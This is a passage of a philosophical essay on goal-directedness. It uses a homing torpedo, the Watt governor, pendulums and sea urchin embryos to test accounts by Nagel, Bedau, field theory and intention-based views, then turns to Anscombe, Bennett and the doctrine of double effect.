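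Nagel adds that the variables must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. He hoped this would exclude things like the marble in the bowl and the pendulum. If someone pulls a pendulum of mass m aside by an angle θ, gravity pushes it back along its arc with a force of mg sin θ. The pendulum can't be at that angle without that force acting on it. In a torpedo, by contrast, any rudder angle is physically compatible with any direction of the ship, and the two are correlated only because somebody wired the rudder to the hydrophones.

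The Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. Nagel points out that before the governor is connected to the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature links the two. Once the governor is connected, he says, the system is goal-directed with respect to a certain speed of the engine's driving wheel.

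It is less clear exactly which speed that is. Suppose the engine normally runs at 100 turns a minute and a heavier load would slow it to 90. Suppose also that for every turn by which the speed falls short of 100, the governor lets in enough steam to add 4 turns. If s is the speed at which the engine settles, then

s = 90 + 4 × (100 − s)

which gives s = 98. Under an equally large reduction in load, the engine would settle at 102. Bedau says that accounts like Nagel's require only that a system oscillates around its goal or gets closer and closer to it. But with a constant heavy load, this engine gets closer and closer to 98. We could say that its goal changes with the load, but it seems more natural to say that the goal is a band of speeds around 100.

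Later effects raise the same problem for the governor as for the torpedo. In a cotton mill, the governor steadies the driving wheel, the spindles, the thickness of the thread and perhaps the owner's income, as well as the spread of its own arms. Nagel names the wheel's speed as the goal state before he applies his condition, so the condition gives no reason to choose the wheel's speed over the thread's thickness.

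### Pendulums that pass the test

Nagel meant his condition only to separate systems that have goals from systems that don't, and Bedau argues that it fails at this too. Nagel doesn't make clear which variables must be independent, so Bedau considers five versions of the condition. Pendulums and marbles, which have no goals, satisfy three of them. He rejects the other two mainly because they exclude systems that clearly have goals.

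Suppose first that a system can have a goal only if at least two independent variables of any kind affect it. An ideal pendulum fails this test, but Bedau describes two modified pendulums that pass. In one, the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature. In the other, the whole pendulum hangs from a balloon, so the pull of gravity changes slightly as the balloon rises and sinks. Both depend on a second independent variable, but neither has a goal. Most real pendulums also pass, as does a marble in a bowl rocking on a pond.

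Perhaps a goal-directed system must have two independent forces that each push it back. This requirement excludes the rubber-band and balloon pendulums, because only gravity returns them to the middle, but it does not exclude the kidneys and muscles. Bedau's counterexample is a steel bob that swings above a magnet, so that gravity and magnetism both pull it back. The requirement also seems too strict for Nagel's own example, the governor, which restores the engine's speed only through the steam valve.

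A defender of Nagel could require the restoring forces to be coordinated, which gravity and the magnet are not. But the kidneys and muscles aren't coordinated either. Each responds only to the amount of water in the blood, so this requirement would also exclude the standard example of a goal-directed system.

Another version requires whatever pushes the system off course to be independent of whatever pushes it back. All the pendulums fail this requirement, but so does every working goal-directed system. When a current swings a torpedo to the left, the swing causes the rudder to move to the right, and without this link the torpedo would not be persistent.

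Nagel's last version, a response to criticism from Woodfield, allows for the link between the disturbing and restoring forces. It requires them to be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about. The disconnected governor matters because it shows that this balance disappears when the system is taken apart. Bedau replies that the same is true of the bowl. If someone shatters it or slices off its sides, pushing the marble no longer produces a force that brings it back. The balance in an intact bowl therefore also depends on how the system is built, so the marble meets Nagel's condition.

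Nagel could answer that the arms of a disconnected governor can still open and close, whereas a marble on a flat table has no restoring force left to vary. But this answer would not work for a bowl made of separate tiles. When the tiles are loose on a bench, the surface under the marble can have any slope at any position, and only arranging the tiles into a bowl makes every slope lead back to the middle.

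Bedau also considers a sixth proposal, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, that the causal link between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau responds with a pendulum that has a balloon, a rubber band and an electromagnet. He hangs it from another pendulum, powers the magnet from a distant waterfall, and makes the temperature depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These changes make the causal link very indirect, but they don't give the pendulum a goal.

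These examples are convincing if one agrees that no pendulum has a goal, as most people do. They are less convincing against definitions based on negative feedback. Bedau says in a note that his conclusions also apply to these definitions, but he doesn't work through an example. In a torpedo, the sound only controls the rudder and a battery supplies the power, whereas gravity moves the pendulum itself. If an engineer gave a pendulum a sensor and a motor that returned it to the middle, it would be less obvious that the pendulum had no goal. So requiring feedback might solve the problem of the pendulum, but it would not determine which of the torpedo's effects, nearer or more distant, is its goal.

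### Broken torpedoes

Another of Bedau's objections matters more for choosing between goals. If a system's goal is whatever state it is plastic and persistent towards, then a malfunctioning system is "directed to the wrong goal".

Suppose a mechanic swaps the wires from the two hydrophones. The rudder now turns away from the louder side, so the torpedo turns until the ship is directly behind it and then moves away. It does this from any starting point and returns to its path away from the ship if a wave knocks it off course, so it is as plastic and persistent as a correctly wired torpedo. On a purely behavioural account, its goal is to get away from ships, and it achieves that goal very well.

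The steering mechanism does not show what the torpedo's goal is. The circuit diagram shows that the wires cross, but not that this is a mistake. An engineer who found only this torpedo, and knew nothing about the war, might take it for a well-made device for keeping away from ships. Similarly, a governor that holds an engine at 80 turns a minute may be a faulty governor for a speed of 100 or a good one for a speed of 80.

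One could accept the result and say that the mechanic gave the torpedo a new goal, so "malfunction" only means that the torpedo does not do what somebody else wanted. This is reasonable for torpedoes but harder to believe about animals. If a disease made a mammal's kidneys hold its blood at a concentration that slowly killed it, most people would say that the regulation had gone wrong, even if nobody had wanted the kidneys to do anything else.

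To say that the system's regulation has gone wrong, we need a standard that the system can fail to meet. Its present dispositions can't supply one, because the fault has changed them. Bedau thinks the missing standard involves value, and others look to design or evolutionary history. An account that used only the mechanism would have to find the standard among the parts. A torpedo could carry a printed specification, but then someone has to explain why the specification, rather than the wiring, sets the standard.

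### Guidance from a surrounding field

The information about the ship's location is in the water, not in the torpedo's circuit. In 2012 the biologist Daniel McShea proposed a theory that starts from this fact, and he has since developed it with Gunnar Babcock. In field theory, as they call it, a larger physical structure, the field, surrounds a goal-directed entity and directs it.

Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, use the torpedo as an example. The ship's sound spreads through the water and forms a field around the torpedo. Because the field is large, the torpedo can start from anywhere within it, which explains plasticity. When a current drags the torpedo off course, the sound still surrounds it and can bring it back, which explains persistence. The motor and electronics are necessary, but Babcock and McShea class them as mechanism and attribute the guidance to the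 field.

They define a field broadly, as any physical structure that is larger than the entity and contains it, including the light around a young sunflower, the Earth's magnetic field around a sea turtle, and the laws and customs around a person buying gum. In embryos, they say, chemical gradients serve as the field. The theory also removes some of the mystery from goals, because nothing in the future has to act on the torpedo.

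McShea uses a helium balloon to explain this kind of causation on his Duke University page. If he moves the balloon 3 centimetres to the left, the atoms inside also move 3 centimetres left on average, although any one of them may be moving right at the time. He doesn't think the atoms have goals. He says goal-directed systems balance direction from above with freedom to wander, since an entity that never strayed would have nothing to correct.

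Babcock and McShea extend the theory to intentions. A person sets out to buy bread, looks for her keys, starts thinking about the car and takes a phone call, but the intention keeps returning her to the errand. They suggest that an intention is itself a field that lies inside the person but outside her thinking, and that it is larger and slower to change than the conscious thoughts it directs. Still larger fields, such as the smell from a bakery or an advertisement that reaches thousands of people, direct the intention in turn.

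McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, call this account of wanting speculative and say that neurobiology neither contradicts nor positively supports it. Even if such a field exists, the account explains only how a want keeps somebody on course, not what makes it a want for bread rather than for toast or a full stomach, all of which the same errand promotes.

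Field theorists such as McShea and Babcock also count the marble in the bowl as goal-directed to some degree, because it moves within a gravitational field. The degree depends on how many levels of structure are nested within each other and how many such hierarchies operate in parallel. The marble has only one level, while a dung beetle has many, with separate systems for steering, smelling, growing and repairing itself.

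Bedau had rejected this move, quoting Nagel's remark that a concept which applied to nearly every process would be superfluous. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree partly answers that worry, because the concept still makes a distinction if beetles are far more goal-directed than marbles. But it doesn't help with the torpedo whose wires are crossed. That torpedo sits in the same sound field as a healthy one and has as many levels of structure, so it should count as equally goal-directed.

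### A goal or only a direction

A torpedo with crossed wires also shows that the field does not determine the goal by itself. The same sound leads a normally wired torpedo towards the ship and this one away from it. Babcock and McShea discuss a similar case, an organism that moves towards light at one stage of its life and away from it at another because a gene has switched. They reply that there are two goal-directed systems. The light directs the organism's movement, and some larger structure within the organism probably directs the gene. They may be right about the gene, but their reply implies that the light alone doesn't determine whether the organism heads for light or darkness.

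The dung beetle is a harder case for inferring a goal from a field. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) describes experiments on beetles that roll balls of dung away from a pile before other beetles can steal them. Beetles that could see the Milky Way moved in straight lines, but they became disoriented when researchers fitted shields to their heads to block their view of the sky. The experiments show that the Milky Way guides the beetles, but nobody thinks they are trying to reach it.

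Babcock and McShea describe the beetle's goal as "away from the dung pile". This is a direction rather than an end state, since the beetle does not head for any particular place. The Milky Way provides a steady reference for moving in a straight line, but it would guide a beetle equally well towards the pile. The beetle's starting point and nervous system determine that it moves away. Likewise, sea turtles from different beaches can use the same magnetic field to return to different places, so something about each turtle must determine which beach it returns to.

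The torpedo's field is more specific because sound gets louder towards its source, which gives the torpedo a direction and an endpoint. But the hit, the explosion and the start of the sinking all happen at that endpoint, so the field is no better than Lee and McShea's scores for determining which of them is the goal.

Field theorists could look for a more specific goal in a larger field. They say that a hammer has its function only within the intentions of the person using it, and they could similarly place the torpedo within the intentions of its crew, and the crew within a navy at war. But each of these fields may direct the torpedo towards something different. Babcock and McShea find the same thing in caribou migration. At a coarse level, the seasons direct the herd, while at a finer level it moves towards places with fewer mosquitoes, which can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day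 from a single animal. They advise researchers to choose levels according to the causal structure of the system. This is good advice for explaining a migration, but it doesn't settle which goal the torpedo has, because its causal structure includes both the sound and the war.

In 2021 Babcock and McShea said they were describing a regularity in how goal-directed systems are organised, not offering necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness. In 2023 they made the stronger claim that fields are necessary but not sufficient. Neither claim implies that a field picks out one goal, so it would be unfair to say the theory fails at its own task when a field does not.

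### Running down and staying alive

In *Living systems are targeted*, Garcia-Valdecasas (2025) objects to field theory mainly because it counts too many physical processes as goal-directed. He distinguishes two kinds of directional change. A terminal process follows the general tendency of things to run down and ends in an increase in entropy (roughly, disorder). A targeted process uses that tendency to keep a system from running down. A ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, losing its energy as heat, seems to be a terminal process. A plant that uses sunlight to build and repair itself is targeted, and it would decay without a supply of energy.

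Garcia-Valdecasas adds that living systems generate their own sources of guidance, so they are targeted with respect to themselves as well as outside fields. He thinks field theory, which models organisms on artefacts, cannot account for this but could improve by adopting his distinction. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* similarly looks for the minimal basis of purpose in the simplest living things.

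Field theorists can draw several possible answers to this objection from their earlier work. McShea and Babcock say that guidance is external only to the thing it guides. A field can be inside an embryo and still outside the cells it directs, so an organism can produce the fields that guide its parts. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, build an account of agency on the same hierarchical ideas. McShea and Babcock also mention hurricanes, which form an eye and an eye wall that help keep the storm going. A hurricane isn't alive, so self-maintenance may not distinguish living things from everything else. They also ask what would explain the coincidence if purpose began exactly when life did.

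These answers address the charge that field theory ignores self-maintenance better than the charge that it covers too much. A marble does nothing to keep itself going, and counting it as slightly goal-directed leaves out that difference. McShea and Babcock measure degrees of goal-directedness by layers of structure, but a set of nested boxes also has many layers. They could reply that layers count only if each one guides the next, but a system with many such layers might still only be running down.

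The distinction between terminal and targeted processes also helps somewhat in choosing a goal. A plant's growth and repair keep it from running down, while the decay that releases its nutrients into the soil is part of running down. This gives us a reason to deny that feeding the soil is the plant's goal, and the reason is based on what the plant does rather than on what people care about. The distinction is much less useful for the torpedo, because its steering doesn't repair or maintain anything, and a successful run destroys the torpedo. If only processes that help a system stay in existence can have goals of their own, then any goal the torpedo has must come from something other than its steering.

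## Asking what the people who launched the torpedo intended

A torpedo's steering doesn't supply its goal, so one proposal is that the goal is whatever outcome the people who built and launched it intended. This explains why a torpedo with crossed wires is faulty, since the navy wanted it to run towards ships. It also rules out many candidate goals. The explosion kills fish and the sinking leaves a wreck for divers to visit, but nobody launched the torpedo for either purpose.

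We can even use intentions to distinguish between outcomes that no experiment can separate, such as the explosion and the pressure wave it always produces. The engineer who designed the warhead may have wanted an explosion only because the wave would break the ship's keel. If so, she intended the explosion as a means to the wave.

### Five launches

Suppose a submarine attacks a destroyer. The gunner wants to hit it and the captain wants to sink it. The admiral who sent the submarine wants to keep the enemy's dockyards busy, so he would rather the destroyer need six months of repairs than sink. The torpedo hits, and the damaged destroyer makes it back to port. The gunner and the admiral have what they wanted but the captain doesn't, so it is unclear whether the torpedo has reached its goal.

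Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes two views that might help to choose among the gunner, the captain and the admiral. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that the naval officer, rather than the torpedo, determines the torpedo's target. But all three people agree about which ship to attack and disagree about what should happen to it. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that a pilot who only follows orders acts as a robot, which leaves the commander's purpose still to explain. By that reasoning, the admiral's purpose takes priority over the captain's. But admirals follow orders too, so the torpedo's goal would then be the government's goal of winning the war, which the submarine's food supplies also serve.

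One could say instead that the torpedo has three goals, one for each person. This is consistent, but "the torpedo's goal" then means "the goal somebody had in firing it".

Navies also fire exercise torpedoes, which carry ballast instead of explosive. Suppose one has the same homing circuit as a live torpedo and makes the same turns after the same ship, but the crew don't want it to sink anything. Supporters of the proposal can point out that if a storeman mixed up the warheads and a practice shot sank a friendly ship, people would call the sinking an accident, even though the steering promoted it just as much as in a real attack. An engineer who works only on the homing circuit can reply that both torpedoes were doing the same thing, which was following a ship.

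Suppose a sailor trips and falls against the firing lever. Nobody meant to launch a torpedo, but it picks up the sound of a ship, follows it through two turns and hits it. The crew's intentions can't supply a goal here. Defenders of the proposal can appeal instead to the makers, who intended torpedoes of this type to hit enemy ships whenever anyone fired them. But if the ship is a neutral ferry, the torpedo has not done what its makers intended, even though it made the same corrections as in a successful attack.

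It is absurdly unlikely, but not contradictory, that a flood could sweep through a scrapyard and leave behind a working torpedo, wired just as an engineer would have wired it. No maker's intentions could give this torpedo a goal. Tugby explains that philosophers such as Nagel, who base goal-directedness on how a system is organised now, can still count a system that arose by accident as goal-directed. Someone who thinks that intentions are necessary has to say that the torpedo has no goal until a person finds it and decides to use it, and that it then acquires one with no change inside it. This is an odd way to acquire a goal, though it is a normal way to acquire a function, as when someone starts using a piece of driftwood as a doorstop.

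A designer can also be wrong about what she has built. Suppose she wants a torpedo that follows warships and tunes it to a sound that she thinks only warships make, but lifeboat motors make the same sound more loudly. The torpedo pursues lifeboats from any direction, turns when they turn, and ignores any warship nearby. Tugby reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener raised a similar case in 1950, in which a weapon is organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. If the designer's intention determined the goal, the torpedo's goal would be to hit warships and it would fail nearly every time. People in the lifeboats could predict its behaviour better by taking its goal to be hitting lifeboats.

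### Taylor against Rosenblueth and Wiener

The example of the weapon with unintended victims comes from a dispute about "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943). *Philosophy of Science* printed a criticism, a reply and a rejoinder together in its October 1950 issue. In the criticism, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) objected to several of the 1943 paper's definitions. He noted, for example, that under these definitions a motionless object would be "behaving" whenever other things moved around it. He also pointed out that the paper never defined the "correlation" in its definition of a goal.

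Nahas recounts some of Taylor's counterexamples to the 1943 paper's definition of purpose. The paper had described a roulette wheel as a device designed for purposelessness. But if someone adds a weight so that the wheel tends to stop at one number, it has a definite final condition and becomes purposeful by that definition. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January becomes purposeful too, because it stops in exact correlation with the start of the year. Taylor also denied that a goal is always an object in the surroundings, since people have searched for the Holy Grail, which doesn't exist. He thought that even a torpedo is aimed at the destruction of the ship and not at the ship.

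Taylor was right that a ship is not an outcome, but destroying the ship is only one of the outcomes that the torpedo's steering promotes. It seems the natural choice of goal because everyone knows why navies fire torpedoes. This gives some support to another of his suggestions, that it is hard to identify the goal of any inanimate thing without tacitly relying on human purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes one of their examples, a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis whether a person or mechanical sense organs and controls steered the car. In a passage that Nahas quotes, they insisted that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act", and not from speculation about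 the structure of whatever is acting. The weapon with unintended victims fits this view well, because if a weapon's purpose lies in what it does, its designer can be as mistaken about that purpose as anyone else.

The car is a less helpful example, because its description already includes the purpose. Suppose one driver wants to kill the man, and another only wants to frighten him but brakes too late. The two cars may move in exactly the same way, but we could still find out that the drivers wanted different things, for instance from a letter one of them had written. If a machine is guiding the car, there may be nothing more to find out, which seems an important difference for anyone who wants to know the purpose of the chase.

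In his rejoinder, Taylor gave his own account, on which behaviour is purposeful when an agent desires something and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about. The agent needn't be conscious of the desire or the belief. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say he had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. On this account a knight can search for the Grail, because he can want it whether or not it exists. A torpedo has no desires or beliefs in the ordinary sense, so all the purposes in a torpedo attack belong to people. The account doesn't explain what makes something a desire to sink a ship rather than just to hit it. And if a man can believe something he has never thought about, Taylor needs some reason why a torpedo can't have beliefs too.

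### The torpedo's goal and the goal of launching it

Much of this dispute is easier to follow if we separate what the torpedo is directed at from what people launched it for. Nahas quotes a similar distinction from Jonas, who accused the cyberneticists of confusing "serving a purpose" with "carrying out" a purpose.

A guard dog's goal can differ from its owner's. The owner keeps the dog to protect his shop. The dog barks at a stranger because it wants him to go away, or perhaps because it has been given biscuits for barking. The owner can be right about why he keeps the dog even if the dog doesn't share his goal.

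The distinction also makes the five launches less puzzling. The gunner, the captain and the admiral had three different goals in launching one torpedo. The crews of the exercise torpedo and the live torpedo had different reasons for launching them, but both torpedoes steered towards ships. The sailor who fired a torpedo by accident had no goal in launching it, but it still steered towards a ship. The designer of the lifeboat-hunting torpedo wanted to hit warships, but she built a torpedo directed at lifeboats.

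In all these cases I have described what the torpedo is directed at by how it steers, but its steering didn't settle whether its goal was the noise, the hit or the sinking. The dog still has wants of its own if we set aside its owner's, but it is less clear that a torpedo has any goal once we set aside what the people who launched it intended.

### Borrowed purposes

Many philosophers think a torpedo has no goal apart from what people intend it to do. On this view, an artefact such as a knife has a purpose only because someone made it or uses it for something, whereas an organism grows and repairs itself through its own activity. Nahas traces this contrast to Aristotle and Kant. The psychologist Warren applied the idea to machines in 1916, writing that self-regulating systems are purposive only insofar as somebody gives them a purpose. Nahas agrees, and argues that a thing has a function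 when it takes part in an agent's goal-directed activity and contributes to the agent's goal, so we can't use artefacts to explain what it is to be an agent.

Larry Wright's "Functions" (1973) held that a thing's function is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of its being there. The homing circuit is in the torpedo because an engineer knew that such circuits bring torpedoes to ships and put one there. Nothing the circuit does explains why it is in the scrapyard torpedo, so on Wright's account it has no function there.

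Christopher Boorse replied in "Wright on Functions" (1976) with the story of a scientist who builds a laser with a hose that carries chlorine gas. The hose springs a leak, and the scientist notices it, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, so Wright's formula implies that knocking him out is the leak's function. Someone who believes in borrowed purposes can reply that this isn't its function because nobody wanted the leak to do that.

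Boorse held that a function is a contribution to a goal, so a chair can get its function from the goals of the person who sits in it. But he also adopted the mid-century idea that goal-directedness depends on how a system is organised to respond, which means that a self-correcting machine can have a goal as well as a function. One can therefore agree with him that a chair's purpose comes from its user without agreeing that a torpedo's does.

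The difference between chairs and torpedoes matters to some extent, because a torpedo keeps correcting its course after the crew that launched it have drowned, when their intentions aren't controlling the rudder. Nahas describes a historical argument by the philosopher Georges Canguilhem that people once found it obvious that machines were extensions of the human body, because somebody had to work them by hand. When machines began to carry their own store of energy, it became easier to forget that they depended on people, which Canguilhem thought was a mistake. A supporter of borrowed purposes can compare the torpedo to a letter that arrives after its sender has died and still has the purpose he gave it, although a letter doesn't correct its own course.

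A goal that comes from somebody else can still be one's own. The gunner may want to hit the destroyer only because the captain told him to, but he does want to hit it. So if the torpedo has no goal of its own, that must be because it lacks something the gunner has, such as desires or a life that can go well or badly, and not simply because its goal came from other people.

Tugby objects that appealing to intentions explains one purposive notion by another. That doesn't make the account circular, because the captain's intention is distinct from the torpedo's goal and can explain it. But the account doesn't help with the plant that regrew its leaves after the hail, because nobody intended the plant to do anything.

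Asking what the crew intended helps identify the torpedo's goal only if their intentions are more definite than the torpedo's steering. Field theory's account of intentions leaves open whether they are.

### The man at the pump

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contains the best-known example of how to sort the effects of an action. A man is pumping water into the tank that supplies a house, and he knows that someone has poisoned the source. The people in the house lead a murderous government, and the poisoner has told him that if they die, better people will take over.

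The man is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the leaders in the house. Anscombe argued that these are four descriptions of one action. They form an ordered series because each gives the reason for the one before. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the leaders. His arm also casts a shadow on some rocks and the pump makes a clicking noise, but these are not part of the series. If someone asked why he was making that noise, he might say he hadn't noticed it or didn't care.

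The same question separates the intended effects of a torpedo attack from the unintended ones. The captain gives the order to fire the torpedo, fires it to hit the destroyer, hits the destroyer to sink it, and sinks it to reach the convoy. His reasons don't include the dead fish or the telegram to a sailor's parents. This improves on the disturbance tests because it explains why some later effects matter and others don't, without moving the goal back towards the rudder.

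Asking about intentions doesn't reduce the list to one goal, because the captain intends the hit, the sinking and the attack on the convoy. Anscombe said that the last description in such a series gives the intention with which the person does everything before it. If the captain's series continues as far as winning the war, that is his intention in firing, and we have the same problem as with the tinned soup. We could stop at the last thing he is doing himself, rather than include what he hopes will follow. The man at the pump is poisoning the leaders, but we would hardly say that he is already bringing in a better government. For the captain, this rule may pick out the sinking, but only if sinking the ship is something he does rather than something he hopes will follow from a hit.

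Anscombe also considered a man who knows that the water is poisoned but pumps it only because that is his job and he wants his pay. She concluded that he poisons the people knowingly but not intentionally. She did not think this made him innocent. The captain likewise knows that sailors will probably drown. If he would be just as satisfied with all of them safe in lifeboats, their deaths are not among his reasons for firing.

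People can lie about their reasons or deceive themselves, and Anscombe ridiculed the idea that someone can choose his intentions by making a little speech to himself. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) suggests a way to check what someone intends. Bratman compares a terror bomber, who wants to kill the children in a school to frighten the enemy, with a strategic bomber, who wants to destroy a munitions factory next to the school and knows that the children will die. Suppose each is also thinking of moving some troops, and learns that the move would cause the enemy to evacuate the school. The terror bomber will look for a way round this problem, while the strategic bomber has no reason to change anything.

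This is a disturbance test for plans. Evacuating the children would prevent their deaths but not the destruction of the factory, so only the terror bomber compensates for it. A person can also compensate for disturbances that a torpedo can't detect. For example, a captain who hears that the enemy has fitted better pumps can fire two torpedoes.

### Bennett's bomber

In his lectures "Morality and Consequences" (1981), Jonathan Bennett argued that even the terror bomber doesn't intend the deaths. The bomber wants to lower the enemy's morale so that the war ends sooner. For that, the enemy has to believe that many civilians are dead, so the civilians only have to seem dead until the war is over. They don't actually have to be dead, because the plan would work just as well if they all got up unharmed the day after the surrender.

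Bratman's test seems to confirm this. An evacuation would interfere with the plan, because civilians who have left the city won't seem dead. But suppose the bomber learned that his bombs had somehow put everyone into a deep sleep that looked just like death and would last until the war ended. He would have no reason to send another raid. His plan requires only that the civilians seem dead, just as the torpedo's goal is only to hit the ship, not to sink it.

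Bennett wanted this argument to show that the distinction between what people intend and what they merely foresee matters less morally than many people think. He wasn't excusing terror bombing. The terror bomber knows he can make civilians seem dead only by killing them. But knowing that an effect is certain doesn't make it intended. If it did, the strategic bomber would also intend the children's deaths.

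The captain's intention to sink the destroyer likewise reduces to needing it out of action until he has attacked the convoy. His plan would succeed even if the destroyer sank and a salvage company raised it in the spring, or if it stayed afloat with its engines and guns disabled. We can ask him whether he meant to sink it for good, but he may never have thought about it, and he may be making up his mind as he answers. People can want a thing without wanting any particular version of it. If the torpedo's goal comes from the captain, it can't be more exact than his.

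One could object that Bennett confuses what a plan strictly requires with what the person intends. An ordinary bomber plans to kill civilians rather than just make them seem dead, because killing is the method he has thought of. Similarly, a cook who decides to boil an egg needs only a hot egg with a firm white, but he still intends to boil it. This is a good objection to the claim that nobody ever intends a death in such cases. It works less well for a bomber who has read Bennett and plans only to make the civilians seem dead, and it would be strange if reading philosophy could make his raid more acceptable.

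### Double effect and the problem of closeness

The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, depends on being able to say what people intend. It says that causing a harm one merely foresees can be permissible even when causing the same harm intentionally, as an end or a means, would be wrong. The good the action does must also be great enough to justify the harm. Supporters use the doctrine to explain why it is wrong to bomb civilians to spread terror, but may be permissible to bomb a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die.

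If Bennett is right, the terror bomber merely foresees the deaths too. Philippa Foot had described the difficulty in 1967 with a story about cave explorers. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water is rising behind him, and the people trapped inside have some dynamite. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they didn't intend to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. His death seems too close to the explosion to be a mere side effect. The problem of closeness is to say how close an effect must be to what someone intends before it counts as intended too.

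Simple rules for deciding which effects a person intends give the wrong results. If people intend every effect they are certain of, the strategic bomber intends the children's deaths. If they intend only what their aim logically implies, the explorers don't intend the fat man's death, because a miracle that puts him back together is logically possible.

Warren Quinn's "Actions, Intentions, and Consequences" (1989) avoids the problem by asking whether the person deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement would further his purpose, and whether they come to harm as a result, rather than whether he intends the harm. The terror bomber needs the explosion to affect the civilians, even if he needs them only to seem dead, whereas the strategic bomber doesn't need the children to be there at all. Quinn thought people have a special objection to being used for purposes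 they haven't agreed to, and that this explains why the terror bombing is worse.

One objection is that Quinn's principle covers people who don't intend anything harmful. Suppose a lifeguard drags an unwilling bystander into a human chain to save six swimmers, foreseeing that the cold water will make the bystander ill. The lifeguard uses the bystander in a way that harms him, so Quinn's principle groups this case with the terror bombing. Quinn could reply that the smaller harm and the six lives saved make the lifeguard's act easier to justify. But his principle is then about using people, and it doesn't settle whether the bomber intended the deaths.

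John Martin Fischer, Mark Ravizza and David Copp argued in 1993 that Quinn hadn't escaped the problem of closeness either. The problem might return if the explorers say they want only to move the rock around the man and have no use for his being in the explosion. We would then need to decide whether blowing up the rock he is wedged in is close enough to blowing him up.

William FitzPatrick's "The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of 'Closeness'" (2006) keeps the focus on harm. He distinguishes between what an intended state of affairs causes and what it constitutes. In the circumstances, being blown to pieces constitutes a man's death rather than causing it as a separate, later event. The explorers who intend to blow him to pieces therefore can't claim to have merely foreseen that he would die. The destruction of the factory, by contrast, causes the children's deaths but doesn't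 constitute them.

This rule gives sensible results for the torpedo. A captain can't say that he wanted only to fill the hull with water until it went under and merely foresaw that the ship would sink, because that is what sinking is. But he can say that he merely foresaw the drownings, because they are an effect of the sinking, and sometimes everyone gets off in time.

The rule has more trouble with slow deaths. If a terror bomber's victims die of their burns a week later, the burns cause their deaths rather than constitute them. It would be odd if the bomber intended to kill the people who died at once but not the people who died in hospital. FitzPatrick could reply that a severe burn is itself a grave harm, and that the bomber intended that harm. He could then still condemn the raid, but he would have to give up the claim that the bomber intended all the deaths. The rule also has trouble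 with Bennett's original bomber, who says that he wants the civilians only to seem dead. To apply the rule to him, we first have to show that he intends the injuries that make them seem dead, and he will describe his intention in a way that leaves those injuries out.

In "So Close, Yet So Far" (2015), Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless rejected several recent solutions to the problem and concluded that it is probably intractable, because someone can nearly always describe an intention finely enough to leave out the harm. They recommended replacing the distinction between intended and foreseen harm with a related principle under which people's intentions still matter.

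## Applying the tests to a developing organism

A sea urchin's growth promotes a long series of effects, including an adult body, offspring and, after its death, a little extra nitrogen on the sea floor. Unlike a torpedo, a sea urchin has no captain whose intentions could identify one of these effects as the goal. We therefore have to go back to disturbances and mechanisms, which embryologists were already studying half a century before the first homing torpedoes.

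### Driesch's half-sized larvae

In the 1880s the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux used a hot needle to kill one of the two cells formed by a frog egg's first division, and watched the other develop. Hans Driesch said in his Gifford Lectures that the surviving cell became a typical half-embryo, as if someone had cut a whole one in two with a razor. The egg apparently did not compensate for the loss of a cell.

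Driesch tried something similar on sea urchins in Trieste in the spring of 1891. His *Entwicklungsmechanische Studien* ("Studies in Developmental Mechanics") describes how he separated the two cells instead of killing one. He put 50 to 100 eggs at the two-cell stage into a glass tube 4 centimetres long and shook it as hard as he could for at least five minutes. A good batch gave him about ten separated cells. Roughly half the separated cells were dead, but he eventually had about fifty that could develop.

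For the rest of the first day, Roux seemed to be right. A normal sea urchin embryo of 16 cells has four small cells at one end. Most of the separated cells divided to form half of this arrangement, and by evening they had formed hemispheres with an open side. Driesch found the idea of a swimming half-embryo strange and expected the hemispheres to die. The next morning he found complete hollow balls of cells, half the usual size, swimming briskly.

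Driesch's embryos grew into small but complete larvae, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. In 1910 Jesse McClendon got the same result with separated frog cells, so Roux probably got half-embryos because he left the dead cell in place.

An egg normally makes one whole larva of the usual size. In the experiment, the embryo still made a whole larva after losing half its cells, but the larva was smaller than usual. The original egg could also produce two larvae instead of one, since each of its two cells could make one. Size could still be part of the goal. The half-embryo had only half of the egg's material and could not yet feed, so it may have lacked the means to correct its size.

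The sea urchin kept its form at a smaller size, but newts can keep their kidney tubules the same size with a different number of cells. *Bioelectric networks*, a 2023 review, describes newts with abnormally large cells. Their tubules contain fewer cells than usual, so the tubules stay the normal size. When the cells are huge, a single cell bends round on itself to form the tube.

It can also be unclear whether an embryo has compensated fully. Driesch reports that the French biologist Laurent Chabry killed one of the first two cells of sea squirt embryos. The other cell developed into a whole animal of half the normal size, but without certain minor organs, such as the otolith, a small structure used for balance. The embryo reached its goal if that goal was a body with both a left and a right side, but not if it was a body with every normal part.

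### Tadpoles with displaced faces

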